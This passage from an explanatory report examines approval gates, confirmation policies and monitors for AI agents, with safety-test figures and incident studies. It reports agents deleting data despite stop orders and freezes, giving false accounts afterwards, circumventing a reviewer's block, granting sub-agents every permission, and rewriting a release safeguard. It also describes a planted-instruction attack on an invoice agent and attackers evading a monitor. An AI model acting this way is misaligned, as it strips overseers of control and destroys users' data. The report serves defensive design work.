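*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) describes a system that estimates how much an alert would disrupt the user, which varies with what the user is doing. The system infers the user's likely activities from evidence such as the calendar, open programs and sound in the office, and averages the disruption over the possibilities. It sends an alert only if the benefit of learning the news now rather than later outweighs that average. It can also combine several messages into one alert. An approval gate has less freedom to delay, because the agent may be unable to continue without an answer, but it could still group a dozen routine deletions into one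 request.

### Checks during long tasks

The formula treats each action separately, whereas in a long task an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied how often a person should check such a task. They first watched eight people supervise agents that booked travel, edited images and did similar jobs. Most followed the same pattern:

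- Confirm: compare the result with what they wanted.
- Diagnose: if it is wrong, go through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
- Correct: tell the agent what to do differently.
- Redo: wait while the agent repeats the work from that step.

A single check at the end can mean a long search and a lot of repeated work, but checking every step takes too much of the user's time. The researchers therefore built a model that finds the schedule with the lowest expected time. If the user last confirmed step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected remaining time is

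*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C*(*j*) + *P*(*i*, *j*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *K*(*m*) + *R*(*m*, *j*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*C*(*j*) is the time the check takes. *P*(*i*, *j*) is the chance that every step since the last check is correct, and *V*(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* to the end under the best schedule. The sum covers every step *m* at which the first error could have happened, and *F*(*m*) is the chance that it happened there. If it did, the user spends *D*(*m*) finding the error and *K*(*m*) explaining the correction, and the agent spends *R*(*m*, *j*) repeating steps *m* to *j*. Planning then resumes from step *m* − 1, the last correct one.

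There is always a check after the final step, so the program starts there and works backwards, choosing the best next check for each possible starting point. In one example, a task has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every operation takes one unit of time. Once step 1 is confirmed, the best schedule has checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

Zhou and colleagues tested these schedules on 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each participant did each kind of task once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

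Every task in this comparison contained an error. When the agent makes no mistake, the extra checks only add time, so the average saving in practice would be smaller and would depend on how reliable the agent is.

The bigger limitation for high-risk actions is that the model minimises time but does not account for harm. In a simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule for an agent that gets 99% of steps right was a single check at the end. About 15% of such tasks would contain an error. If the error was a permanent deletion, the user would discover it only at the final check, and the "redo" stage could not restore the data.

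Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest adding money and risk to the costs. They also suggest studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. A sensible arrangement would hold every dangerous step for approval and use the schedule for the others. In the disk-space case, the agent would need the administrator's approval for every deletion. The administrator would also check the agent's list of large files early, before the agent builds a plan on a misreading.

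### Sorting actions into execute, ask and refuse

Many automatic reviewers only classify actions as safe or unsafe. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) argue in *Safety Sentry* that this fails to separate actions nobody should take from actions that may be fine if the user agrees. They trained a small model to choose whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse.

Some of the training data came from an agent working on live copies of business software, including systems for medical records, passwords and customer tickets. The researchers added steps from five existing benchmarks, for a total of 9,203 steps. Two language models independently labelled each step. The researchers settled disagreements and checked all 1,436 steps in the test set.

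The labels follow fourteen triggers. Four are for actions to execute, such as reading data or making a small, contained change. Five are for cases where the agent should ask first: a missing detail, unclear authority, an irreversible action with high impact, an ambiguous target, and an unverified assumption. The last five are for actions to refuse, such as leaking data, destroying audit records and stealing credentials. Deleting "old-test" meets at least two of the triggers for asking, because it is irreversible and the agent has not verified that the volume is unused. Resetting a password for a third party is listed as credential theft, which is the danger in Dayos's first tier.

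For each action that it does not refuse, the model compares the probability it gives to "execute" with the probability it gives to "ask". Developers set the share that "execute" must reach before the action can run, and they can raise it to get more questions without retraining the model.

| Test | Model | Correct | Asked needlessly | Failed to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar services and benchmarks | Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
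| Familiar services and benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Email service absent from training | Safety Sentry | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| Email service absent from training | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.8% | 11.5% | 20.5% |

"Asked needlessly" is the share of actions that should have run without a question but prompted one, and "failed to ask" is the share that needed a question but ran anyway. Safety Sentry's lead over Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate general-purpose model, shrinks from 18 percentage points to less than five on the unfamiliar email service, so much of the lead probably comes from training on similar examples.

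The threshold behind the first row minimises the sum of the two error rates, so a needless question counts as much as a missing one. That is far too lenient when an interruption costs $2 and the potential loss is $20,000. Failing to ask about one in twenty actions that need a question may be acceptable for calendar entries, but not for live storage. Developers could raise the threshold, but it would be safer to have a fixed rule that always stops permanent deletions and let the model sort the less drastic actions.

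### Why "risky" has no single answer

The right label can also depend on the user. Chen and colleagues included a short user profile in some of their examples. A cautious user might want to confirm every irreversible change, while a permissive one has approved certain routine work in advance, so the agent may need to ask one user but not the other about the same action. On examples where the profile changed the right answer, Safety Sentry was correct 87.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 56.5%. In a separate test, contradictory or outdated profiles lowered Safety Sentry's accuracy from 87% to 81%. A company that relies on stored preferences would need to keep them up to date.

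People disagree even about the same case. Pochampally's three annotators had an agreement score of 0.543 on whether the agent should act, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simulated reviewers in Turan's study also agreed only moderately. Some of the disagreement is about which actions a request covers. Every model was much less likely to take an action the user had not asked for, but in 8 of 12 such cases most annotators still wanted the agent to go ahead.

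The formula helps to locate these disagreements, though it does not remove them. Two people may disagree about whether the user wants the volume deleted, which is a question about *p*, or about how much its loss would hurt, which is a question about *L*. More evidence can help with the first question, but the answer to the second depends partly on who bears the loss. The administrator deals with every interruption, while the payroll department bears the loss of a volume, so an administrator who sets the threshold alone may well set it too high.

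### Harmless steps that add up

A gate that evaluates each step separately can let a harmful series through. Suppose an agent misreads an order and makes 100 payments of $50 each to the wrong supplier. With the same $2 interruption and attentive reviewer, a $50 payment needs a notice only if the chance of a mistake is above 4.4%, so at a 1% chance every payment runs without one. But all 100 payments depend on the same reading of the order, so the loss at stake is $5,000. That lowers the threshold to about 0.04%, which means the agent should have asked before the first payment.

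A limit on total spending would stop such a series partway. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends budget caps, along with restrictions on file and network access, for actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. The limit has to cover the whole task, since an agent could make any number of payments that each stay below a per-payment limit.

Totals do not help when the harm comes from how the steps relate. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, an agent sends an approved auditor a file that it had earlier filled with data the user wanted to keep private. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a trigger would have to track where the file's contents came from.

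## Making the agent wait for an answer

Suppose a company wants its operations agent to get approval for every deletion. It can tell the model to ask first, usually with a sentence in the prompt, or it can build an approval gate into the program that carries out the model's tool calls, so that no deletion runs until someone has answered. Either way, the agent waits for a reply when the model asks for approval. But if the model fails to ask, only the gate will stop the deletion, which is why IMDA prefers controls in the surrounding system.

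In 5 of the 14 sets of product rules that Wang and colleagues examined, the rules are instructions that work only if the model follows them. Rules that users write in ordinary language are usually of this kind, because stricter rules require a configuration file or code, so people who cannot program tend to get the weakest enforcement.

### Instructions that failed

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm, Yue told the agent to stop, but it kept running commands, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

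Yue says the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can only read a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the program replaces the older part with a shorter summary. Her instruction got lost in the process. It had worked well on a small test inbox, and she called moving from there to the full inbox a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The mistake is easy to make because a test too short to trigger compaction cannot reveal this problem.

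Yue's messages telling the agent to stop were also just text for the model to read. A stop button that shuts down the program would not depend on the model's response. Wang and colleagues list OpenClaw among the products that offer approval gates and enforceable rules, so Yue could probably have required approval for deletions.

In the other well-known case, in July 2025, the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that a "code and action freeze" was supposed to prevent any change to live systems at the time. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after its queries came back empty and had violated explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

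The agent's account of its own motives is weak evidence, since it also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, and he then restored it. But the deletion ran during the freeze, so no software was enforcing the freeze for that command. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live data during development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better ways to restore data, and work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation would do the most to prevent a repeat, because it protects live data even if an agent ignores every instruction.

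An agent can also remember an instruction but interpret it too loosely. In its system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report that accompanies the model), OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mostly to the model being overeager to complete the task and assuming that an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. An administrator's instruction to "check with me before deleting anything important" may not stop such a model from deleting "old-test", because it may have already concluded that "old-test" is unimportant. If the disk is almost full and the deletion is the quickest way to finish, the model may put the task ahead of the instruction.

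Training a model to be careful avoids the compaction problem, because the model no longer relies on a warning in the conversation. But training doesn't guarantee careful behavior either. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' data without the extra cautionary prompts it had used for earlier models. On a test of this, the largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83, slightly below its predecessor's 0.88.

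### How often models ask

The GPT-5.6 card also has scores for asking the user to confirm an action while operating a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for other confirmations. Models going back to GPT-5.2 had similar scores. OpenAI does not define the measure, but it is presumably the share of cases in which the model asked when it should have. If so, an agent that makes 50 payments, with an independent 98% chance of asking before each one, has only a 36% chance of asking about all of them.

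OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures what happens when models do realistic office work, such as handling email, sales records and web purchases. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks tricky, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files, but each task had a safe solution. It ran them with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to pause for the user's approval. The comparison shows fairly directly how much such instructions achieve.

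| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

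For GPT-5.6 Sol, the instructions prevented about four in five unauthorised transactions. They made much less difference for GPT-6 Astra, which was already far more careful without them. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was still 4.3% with the policy. The rate in ordinary work should be lower, but a company that handles large payments would still want the agent to wait for approval.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.4% is also hard to reconcile with its 0.98 for confirming financial transactions, unless the transaction test was much easier. A company should therefore not assume that a high confirmation score predicts how its own agent will behave. Neither set of figures measures how often the models asked needlessly, so a model that asked about everything might score very well on both.

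### How an enforced gate works

When an agent operates a web browser, the gate must intercept each click before it happens. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* describes such a model's output as a "function call of the proposed next action", and the gate checks this call.

**Intercepting the call.** The gate compares each call with its triggers and holds the ones that match. This works only if the agent cannot bypass the gate. A gate on the PocketOS agent's normal tools, for example, would not have intercepted the deletion that the agent sent directly to Railway. It is safer to keep the credentials for deletions inside the gate, which uses them only after an approval. The agent then cannot send a deletion itself unless it finds an access token elsewhere.

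**Saving the agent's state.** The administrator may take hours to answer, and the program or the server could restart in the meantime, so the gate stores the pending call, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. It should store them outside the text that the model reads, where compaction cannot alter them. When the answer arrives, the agent continues from where it stopped.

Each notice needs its own identification number, so that a reply to one request cannot approve another. This matters when an agent has several requests open and the administrator answers "yes" in a chat window.

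**Receiving the answer.** The administrator can allow the deletion, refuse it or change it, for instance by replacing "old-test" with another volume's name. A changed call is a new action, so the gate should check it against the triggers again and show the final version before it runs.

An agent may try to get around a refusal. In one of OpenAI's tests for the Astra card, an automatic reviewer blocked a command and told the model not to try anything similar. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting a similar command, while Astra never did. In a second test, which used obstacles such as "access denied" errors, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but the results suggest that a refusal to delete "old-test" should also cover other actions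 with the same effect, such as erasing the volume's contents.

The action that runs can differ from the one the reviewer approved. To prevent this, the gate ties the approval to the exact call. When the gate sends the notice, it calculates a fingerprint from the tool's name, all the arguments (the specific values in the call) and the account the action affects. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any of these change, and the approval is valid only for that fingerprint. Just before running the call, the gate calculates the fingerprint again. If the two differ, the gate blocks the call and sends the reviewer a new notice.

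The arguments must also identify the target precisely. Somebody could give the label "old-test" to a different volume next week, so the approval should name the volume's permanent identifier. The gate should fill in the values of any variables in a command before it calculates the fingerprint or shows the command to anyone. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted user files in a handful of cases after mishandling the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory. The model was running in a mode that gave it full access without a sandbox (a closed-off area that limits what an agent can reach). But a reviewer who saw only the variable's name could easily have approved the same command.

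Binding does not stop the rest of the system from changing. If a payroll service starts using the volume ten minutes after the administrator approves its deletion, the fingerprint still matches. The gate should therefore repeat any check the decision relied on, such as whether a service is using the volume. An approval should also work only once and expire after a short time, because the facts behind it get less reliable over time.

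The log should include the notice as the reviewer saw it, the answer, the reviewer's identity, the call that ran and its result. Ahmed reports that after the OpenClaw incident, the researcher Kate Crawford called for audits that trace what went wrong from end to end and establish who is responsible. Such an audit is impossible if the log contains only the word "approved".

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific computing that handles identity well. Agents work under the identity of the user they are helping, with that user's permissions, and changes require the user's approval. Every job that an agent submits to the shared computers carries the user's name. The name makes clear who is accountable, but not whether the person or the agent decided to submit the job, so the approval record has to show that.

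### When nobody answers

The administrator may be asleep when the notice arrives. The gate can keep waiting, pass the notice to a colleague, or either cancel or run the call after a time limit. Running the call without an answer treats silence as approval, even though the administrator may not have seen the notice. That is acceptable for an action that is easy to undo, but not for a permanent deletion.

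Cancelling is usually the right default for deletions, since the volume can still be deleted in the morning. But if the disk fills up at 3 am while the agent waits, the services that use it may stop. The company should therefore choose a reversible fallback in advance, such as compressing old log files, so that the agent can free up space without permission to delete anything.

Waiting is less of a burden if the agent can do other work in the meantime. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and continue with work that does not depend on the answer. According to OpenAI, if the user does not reply, the model proceeds with sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for input on consequential decisions. This is a good way to handle small questions. For dangerous actions, it has the same weakness as any instruction, because the model judges which decisions are consequential.

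The model may also misjudge whether anyone has answered. For the Astra card, the UK's AI Security Institute put the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions in 81% of cases, but in 27% it proceeded after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning had identified the messages as automated. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so it could behave differently with real systems. A gate would not count an automated message as an answer, because it would accept a decision only from the reviewer's own login, through a channel the agent cannot write to.

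### Agents that start other agents

An agent can hand part of a task to another agent, known as a sub-agent, and IMDA notes that it can do this in the same way that it calls a tool. A gate that checks only the first agent's calls would miss the sub-agent's actions. The operations agent might ask a storage agent to "free up 400 gigabytes", which sounds harmless, and the storage agent might then delete "old-test". Approving the request should not count as approving the deletion. The sub-agent's calls have to go through the same gate, and the notice has to reach a person rather than the agent that delegated the task.

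Sub-agents should also not get more freedom than the agent that started them. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. In one, a user asked for an hourly helper to monitor and fix failing checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission for the company's chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. In another, a user asked for an emergency release from unreviewed code, and Astra rewrote the script that prevented such releases. Asking for the release does not mean the user wanted to weaken the safeguard.

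Such cases were rare. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of the tasks, or 0.063%, as seriously misaligned. But a single change to a gate's settings can let any number of later actions through. Agents should therefore be unable to change those settings, or should need approval from someone who sees exactly which checks the change would remove.

### Approvals that cover later actions

Many products let the reviewer choose "always allow", which approves the current action and similar ones in future. Wang and colleagues found that this is the most common way to reduce the number of notices, and they consider it the worst for long-term security. Each click lets the agent do more without asking, and users rarely revoke permissions. The paper names only two products that support narrowing permissions, Cursor and OpenClaw, although its appendix also mentions editing Claude Code's settings. None of the 21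 products shows users how much the agent's permissions have grown during a session.

A reviewer who chooses "always allow" sees one action but approves a whole category. An administrator who approves deleting a temporary file may think the permission covers only temporary files, while the gate applies it to every use of the delete command. A better version would state its limits, for example "delete files in the temporary folder, up to 10 gigabytes, until Friday". The gate could then bind the approval to a range of arguments, just as it binds an ordinary approval to exact ones. Permanent deletions of live storage should not have an "always allow" option.

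Approving a plan also covers later actions. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve its plan and later to review the finished code changes. This suits programming because the second check comes before the changes take effect. A plan to "remove unused volumes" is much riskier to approve, since the agent may not yet have identified which volumes are unused. The gate should still hold each deletion for approval once the agent has identified the specific volume.

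### How current products differ

Wang and colleagues compare approval systems along six dimensions. They describe the systems using public documentation as of April 2026, so some products may have changed or may have features the documents omit.

| Dimension | Simplest or most common form | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | One command or call (Manus, ChatGPT Actions) | A plan (Devin), a file edit (Claude Code), extra permissions (Gemini CLI) |
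| How much one answer covers | One command (Cursor, Windsurf) | A plan (Devin), a whole session (Copilot CLI) |
| What triggers the pause | Every action (Claude Code by default) | Leaving a sandbox (Codex), estimated risk (Cursor), the agent's low confidence (Microsoft Agent Framework) |
| What the user can answer | Allow or deny (ChatGPT Actions) | Allow and remember (Claude Code), edit first (LangChain), add comments (Devin) |
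| How the product limits interruptions | "Always allow" (Manus) | Free action inside a sandbox (GitHub Copilot), no approvals at all (Copilot CLI's "YOLO" mode) |
| What the user sees | "Allow this action?" or the bare command (Manus, Claude Code) | An explanation of the risk (Gemini CLI), the exact changes to a file (Devin), a summary with details on request (GitHub Copilot) |

These choices affect one another. If the agent pauses before every command and each answer covers only one command, a single request to reorganise some code can produce dozens of notices, which makes "always allow" very tempting. A product that pauses only when the agent leaves a sandbox sends far fewer notices, but its safety then depends on what the agent can reach inside the sandbox, which at Replit included the live database.

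Few of the products let the user edit an action before approving it, although editing would often be the most helpful response. An administrator who agrees that the disk needs space but doubts that "old-test" is unused could change the deletion to a backup. If the only options are "allow" and "deny", the administrator has to refuse and hope that the agent proposes something better.

Notices also vary in detail depending on what the user is approving. They give the most detail for file edits and plans, but most notices are about single commands and usually show only the command itself. A programmer may be able to judge a command from its text, but most other people cannot. Even a programmer cannot tell from a deletion command whether the payroll system still needs the storage volume being deleted.

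## Showing the action and its consequences

In the disk-space case, a prompt that shows only the command might read:

> Allow this command?
>
> `volume delete vol-4821 --force`

The prompt is accurate, but an administrator who doesn't know what vol-4821 is can only guess. A fuller notice about the same call could read:

> Delete volume "old-test" (vol-4821, 400 GB) from the main storage server?
>
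> Your request: "Please free up some disk space."
>
> Effect: erases 212,000 files. The payroll service has this volume attached and last wrote to it yesterday at 18:04.
>
> Undo: not possible. The latest backup is from 3 March.
>
> Earlier steps: the agent listed all volumes at 10:14. It has not opened this one or checked what uses it.

The line about payroll is reason enough to refuse. If it instead read "No service has used this volume since 2024", the administrator could approve the deletion with some confidence. Fuller notices might therefore also reduce needless refusals.

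### Where the facts come from

The fuller notice contains five facts, and the gate can get all of them without asking the agent.

| Fact | Source | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action and target | The saved call, with identifiers translated into names | The right command aimed at the wrong volume |
| What will change | The storage system, or a trial run | A service still uses the volume |
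| Whether anyone can undo it | Backup records and the provider's deletion rules | The agent is counting on a backup that doesn't exist |
| What the user asked for or ruled out | The user's own message, word for word | Nobody asked for a deletion |
| Which earlier steps led here | The gate's log | The agent chose the volume by its label, or after reading a planted file |

Some evidence suggests that reviewers want these facts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests from agents and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 67.3% said they were less likely to allow an action that did not fit the task, and 81.3% said they were more likely to allow one with a clearly limited scope. Yet only 31.8% said they check which file a request names, and 25.2% said they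 focus on the command or the title. These answers are self-reported and may make people's habits look better than they are. Still, a bare command gives reviewers little help in judging whether an action fits the task.

The user's original request matters most when the agent has permission to do more than the user asked. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The permission allowed those changes, so only the request showed that the agent had gone too far.

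Salerno and colleagues also recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible and how to reverse it. The method matters because restoring a file from the trash takes seconds, while restoring a database from a backup might take a day and lose everything written since the backup. For "old-test", the administrator could use the date of the latest backup to estimate how much payroll data the company would lose.

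### Why a command does not reveal its effects

A command names a program and gives it values to work with. The command's effects depend on the program's code, the files the program finds and the computer's settings, none of which appear in the command itself.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of commands whose text doesn't show everything they will do. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code `setup.py` contains. The command `cargo build` compiles a program written in Rust and also runs scripts from any outside packages the program uses. A malicious package could use such a script to read the user's private login key and change the computer's settings. The approval prompt would look the same with or without the malicious package.

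Even a command with no hidden code can mislead a reviewer. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", a symbol that also stands for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead. A reviewer who knew that the agent was trying to remove a stray file could easily have missed the double meaning.

Long commands can instead make a trivial action look complicated. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the file for the result. Showing the one-word change would have taken less space than showing the script, so a more informative notice is not always longer.

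#### What 290 reports show

These examples come from a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 158 of them describe confirmed harm done by an agent. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and the other 83 describe a flaw that had not yet caused harm.

User review was among the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of them, actions went through on automatic approval, typically because the user had switched the prompts off. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not tell the user enough. (The two figures add up to more than 105 because some reports involved both.)

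Better notices could have helped directly in the 31 cases. For users who had turned notices off, they could have helped only by being useful enough that those users left them on. Zhong and colleagues blame excessive and uninformative prompts for driving users to allow everything. That is plausible, but their counts cannot show how many of the 80 users would have kept better prompts on.

The counts also don't measure how often bare commands lead to harm in ordinary use, because most of the reports are issues posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and people rarely post about a prompt that worked. The software around the model, including its filters and sandboxes, contributed to more reports than user review did, with 218. The model itself contributed to 168.

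In the reports that showed whether the data was recoverable, 40% of cases involved at least some permanent loss, 29% required substantial effort to recover, and 31% were easy to fix. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and made false claims about what had happened in 11%. In one case it reported no problems right after erasing a file. This is a good reason to take the facts about an action's effects from the storage system rather than from the agent, even in notices that arrive after the action.

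#### Running the command first

Because nobody can tell from a command what its effects will be, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets the agent run the command and then shows what it did. YoloFS keeps all changes in a separate area and leaves the real files untouched. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes together and decides whether to apply them to the real files, since the agent cannot apply them itself.

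The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, and they stayed in the separate area for the user to accept or reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents with the usual prompts (99%) and interrupted the user less.

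As in *Shall We Approve?*, seeing the file changes before they became final helped a lot. But the three remaining tasks still depended on a user reading the final list carefully, and that list could be long after a big task.

The approach also works only for changes that a computer can hold back. Reading a password cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. YoloFS also cannot hold back an email, a payment or a deletion on another company's servers. For "old-test", the administrator could get some of the same benefit by having the agent detach the volume and delete it a week later. If payroll depended on the volume, payroll would fail while the data still existed.

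### When every step looks harmless

Some actions are still dangerous when the reviewer sees exactly what they will do. Hossain and colleagues designed an experiment around such actions.

In the full example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions planted in one supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Nothing in the request itself looks wrong, but the attachment contains the rows the user wanted to withhold.

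Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier steps or to the origin of a file. A reviewer can recognise a local violation from the call and its arguments alone, as when an agent proposes to send money to a prohibited recipient. Highlighting the recipient would help against that local violation but not in the invoice case, where the recipient is fine.

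#### Tracking where a file came from

The researchers built a monitor that shows reviewers the missing connection by recording each tool call and its effects. It never relies on the agent's account of its actions.

The monitor keeps a list of everything that went into each file. Let *A*(*f*) be that list for file *f*. When the agent writes a new file *f* from the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the monitor makes sure that

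*A*(*f*) ⊇ *A*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *A*(*x*ₖ)

The new file inherits the origins of all its inputs. This rule is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have read an input without copying anything from it. But it means that renaming a file or passing the data through other files does not hide where the data came from.

In the invoice case, the monitor can't judge a file only by where its data came from, because even a proper file of summary totals is calculated from the raw rows. The monitor therefore also checks how the agent made the file and compares that with the user's instructions. It returns "violation" if the proposed action would break the instructions, "unknown" if its record of the file's history is incomplete, and "allowed" otherwise. The separate "unknown" is sensible because a missing record isn't evidence of either safety or harm.

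#### Four ways to present the same request

In the experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each used one of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, six about legitimate requests and six about violations, for a total of 960. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps. Two thirds of the violations were cumulative.

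The conventional prompt showed a short description of the action. The second interface added the exact arguments of the call. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of the agent's steps.

The fourth interface, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the consequence. It quoted the user's instructions at the top, with the file's history and the exact pending action below. Just above the buttons, a statement connected the history to the action. In the invoice case, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it. Reviewers could open the log entries behind the statement. The ledger did not label the action a violation, so reviewers still had to compare it with the instructions themselves.

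| Interface | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

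"Comprehension" is the share of questions about the requests that people answered correctly, and "workload" is measured with a standard questionnaire on how demanding they found the work.

The clearest result is that adding the arguments, the instructions and the log cut approvals of violations from 55.0% to 32.5%, which is almost three quarters of the total improvement. The experiment can't show which of these facts helped most, because the third interface added the instructions and the log together. Quite possibly, much of the improvement attributed to the long log came from the user's one-line instructions. An interface with the arguments and the instructions but no log would have tested this, and it would also have been the cheapest to build.

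It is much less certain that organising the facts helps. People approved 29 of 120 violations with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people, tasks and the order of decisions, the researchers estimate that the ledger reduced these approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger is more likely to help than to hurt, but the data are compatible with no effect. The study had only 20 people per interface, which was too few to settle this. If the true effect is about eight points, it would probably take more than twice as many people to show it.

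The ledger's advantage of about five points in comprehension is uncertain for the same reason. The evidence that it saves time is a little better. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero.

Fuller notices did not reduce needless refusals. People approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the ledger than with the conventional prompt, though the difference was seven decisions out of 120 and may be chance. People who see more details may also find more to worry about, or a screen full of history may make an ordinary request look suspicious.

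#### Where the ledger still failed

The ledger seemed most useful in the 12-step tasks, where people approved 13 of 60 violations with it and 20 of 60 with the log, probably because a long log takes the most work to piece together. But when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each interface.

These groups are small and overlap, so the second result is weak evidence that the ledger fails on such chains. Hossain and colleagues' explanation is reasonable, though. If raw rows go into a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet into a report and the report into an archive, one sentence about the archive leaves out most of the chain. The reviewer then has to trust the sentence or reconstruct the chain from the log. For these cases, the researchers suggest a small diagram of the file's history or a step-by-step derivation.

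The experiment also assumed that the consequence statements were correct, but in real use the monitor has to find the violations first. In a separate test on 120 violations, the monitor raised an alert for 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It found 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones, and it wrongly flagged 5 of 120 legitimate actions.

The test also showed that the monitor needs the user's instructions and records linking files to their sources. Without the links, it found only 60.0% of cumulative violations. Without the instructions, it found 37.5%, and its false alarm rate rose from about 4% to 12.5%. A generic warning about sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for a check against what the user has forbidden.

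In a real company, some tools will not report everything they do. When the researchers removed part of the records, the monitor found 63.8% of cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" let only 76.7% of legitimate tasks finish. An attacker who adapted to the monitor reduced its detection of cumulative violations to 75.0%.

When the monitor misses a violation, its statement may reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have looked more closely. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose testing deliberately wrong statements. Until someone runs that test, the 24.2% is best read as the result for a monitor that makes no mistakes.

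The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. With blocking on, one agent completed 6 harmful actions in 120 runs under attack, down from 52, and another completed 7, down from 58. Each agent finished four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The first agent proposed 58 harmful actions, so about one in ten still ran, whereas people using the ledger approved nearly one in four. The comparison is rough because the cases differed, but asking a person seems wasteful when the monitor has already detected that an action breaks the user's instructions. A person can add more when the verdict is "unknown", if the notice states which evidence is missing.

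### A precedent in payment law

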